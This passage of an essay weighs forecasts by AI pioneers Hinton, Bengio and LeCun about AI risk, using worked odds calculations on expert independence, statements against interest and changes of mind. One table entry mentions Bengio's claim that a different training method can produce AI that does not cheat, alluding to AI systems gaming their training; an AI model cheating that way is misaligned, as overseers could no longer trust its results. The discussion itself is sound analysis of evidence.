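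Their later forecasts are less impressive. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Deep learning became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept training radiologists and demand for them grew. In January 2022 LeCun said that a language model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering questions about such situations. Bengio has said that researchers once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and that it might now take only a few years.

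LeCun has underestimated language models once, so his claim that larger ones will never reach human level deserves some caution. Hinton was too quick to assume that a new ability would change a profession, and a similar error could lead him to expect an AI disaster too soon. Each is a single case, chosen because it is well known, so neither should count for much.

Some of their recent statements could eventually add to their records:

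| Who | Prediction | Deadline | What a fair test would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI could cause a crisis like Chernobyl, such as a vast power cut or a week without payments | End of 2027 | A probability, and a way to decide whether AI was responsible |
| Bengio | A different kind of training can produce AI that does not cheat | None | A comparison with AI trained in the usual way |
| LeCun | Larger language models will not reach human-level AI | None | A date, a test of human level and a definition of a language model |

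Hinton made his prediction to The Guardian in November 2026. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* describes the kind of crisis he meant, and the Hungarian news site 444 reports that he thought it could come "this year or next". Because he said only that it could happen, he would not be proved wrong if 2027 passed without one. A big power cut would prove him right only if investigators could show that AI had caused it, since major disruptions can happen without an attack. In July 2024 a faulty software update disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world.

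LeCun's prediction is even harder to score. Companies keep adding other methods to their language models, so if one of these models reached human level, he could say it was no longer just a larger language model. He might be right, but he would need to have said beforehand which additions would make it something else.

Even a perfect score on these predictions would not show who is right about extinction. The results of the forecasting tournament suggest that people who are good at predicting progress over a few years do not consistently agree about the long-term danger.

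### How far three opinions should move a listener

Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that the risk from AI is serious. Suppose also that pioneers warn 60 per cent of the time when a risk is serious and 40 per cent of the time when it is not. These invented rates describe pioneers who know something but are often wrong.

In 1,000 cases like this, the risk would be serious in 50. A pioneer would warn in 30 of those and in 380 of the other 950. After one warning, the chance that the risk is serious is therefore 30 in 410, or about 7 per cent.

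The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 5 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 19. A warning is 1.5 times as likely when the risk is serious (60 divided by 40), so it multiplies the odds by 1.5. A dismissal is only two-thirds as likely when the risk is serious (40 divided by 60), so it multiplies them by two-thirds. One warning and one dismissal cancel out. If the three founders formed their opinions independently, two warnings and one dismissal have the same effect as a single warning:

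1.5 × 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.5

The listener again ends up at about 7 per cent.

But the founders did not form their opinions independently, because they trained on the same problems, read the same papers and have talked to one another for decades. Suppose that Bengio adopts Hinton's view half the time and makes up his own mind the other half. Once Hinton has warned, Bengio will warn 80 per cent of the time if the risk is serious and 70 per cent of the time if it is not. His warning then multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by only 80/70, or about 1.14, which raises the listener's estimate to 5.7 per cent instead of 7.3.

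LeCun's dismissal keeps its full weight in this example, even if he was just as likely to copy Hinton. If he had copied Hinton, he would have warned of AI risk, so his dismissal must come from his own judgement. In a group of people who tend to agree, a listener can learn more from a dissenter than from another supporter.

The listener's starting point matters much more than any of this:

| Chance before hearing the founders | After, if they judged independently | After, if Bengio copies Hinton half the time |
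|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 27% | 22% |
| 50% | 60% | 53% |

People who disagree about AI risk before listening to the founders will disagree almost as much afterwards. They would do better to discuss why their views differed to begin with.

The results also depend on the invented rates, and nobody has measured the true ones. If pioneers warned about only 20 per cent of the harmless cases, as in the earlier example of 200 products, two independent warnings and one dismissal would raise the probability of harm from 5 per cent to 19 per cent.

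The error from assuming independence grows with the number of experts. If 100 researchers judged independently, with the same 60 and 40 per cent rates, and 60 of them warned while 40 did not, the odds would rise by a factor of more than 3,000. A listener who started at 5 per cent would end up above 99 per cent. A 60–40 survey split doesn't justify that much certainty, because researchers in one field share too much evidence, and too many possible mistakes, for each opinion to count as independent evidence.

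This way of counting also treats every opinion as either a warning or a dismissal. Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction is a warning to someone who thought the risk was negligible, but it should reassure someone who thought extinction was more likely than not.

### Changes of mind and statements against interest

Some warnings deserve more weight than this calculation gives them. The value of a warning depends on how much more likely the speaker was to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. Someone who warns about every new technology would have warned about AI either way, so their warning is hardly any evidence.

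People seldom say things that harm their own interests without a good reason. An AI company's employee might publicly warn 30 per cent of the time if the danger were serious and only 5 per cent of the time if it were not. Such an employee stays silent more often than the pioneers, but the employee's warning would multiply the odds of serious danger by six, raising a listener's estimate from 5 to 24 per cent. Silence would lower the 5 per cent estimate only slightly, to just under 4 per cent, because employees usually have reasons to stay silent.

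Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence has some of this force, because he made it while working there, shortly before the company sold shares to the public. But Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned about safety, so an employee may risk less by saying such things there than at another company. LeCun thinks that talk of AI killing everyone is terrible marketing. If he is right, the people who talk this way are probably sincere, though they may still be mistaken.

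Hinton's warnings partly count as statements against interest, because they make his life's work look dangerous. He told the BBC that this makes him very sad. But he also said that AI would have been developed without him and that he would make the same choices again. He accepts little blame, so his warnings go against his interest less than newspaper headlines about his regret suggest. Bengio went further against his own interest when he said he should have seen the risks earlier, because he was admitting a mistake.

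A pioneer's change of mind can count for more than a view held all along. Someone who was relaxed about AI for decades and then began to warn about it has probably seen evidence strong enough to change their view. Temperament is a less likely explanation, since they had the same temperament before. If such a person would switch to warning 30 per cent of the time when the danger is serious and 10 per cent of the time when it is not, the switch would raise a listener's estimate of the chance of serious danger from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

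People can often look at a pioneer's evidence directly. Hinton changed his mind after seeing what a language model could do, and millions of people have now used better ones. Anyone who already worries more because of these models would count the same evidence twice by also giving full weight to Hinton's change of mind. For the same reason, Hinton and Bengio do not count as two independent converts if the same few years of progress persuaded them both.

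LeCun has not changed his mind, but that alone doesn't show whether he is being loyal to his early beliefs or has soundly judged that nothing important has changed. A listener could learn more by asking him what result would worry him. A warning from him that world models are dangerous would also deserve attention, because his own company is building them.
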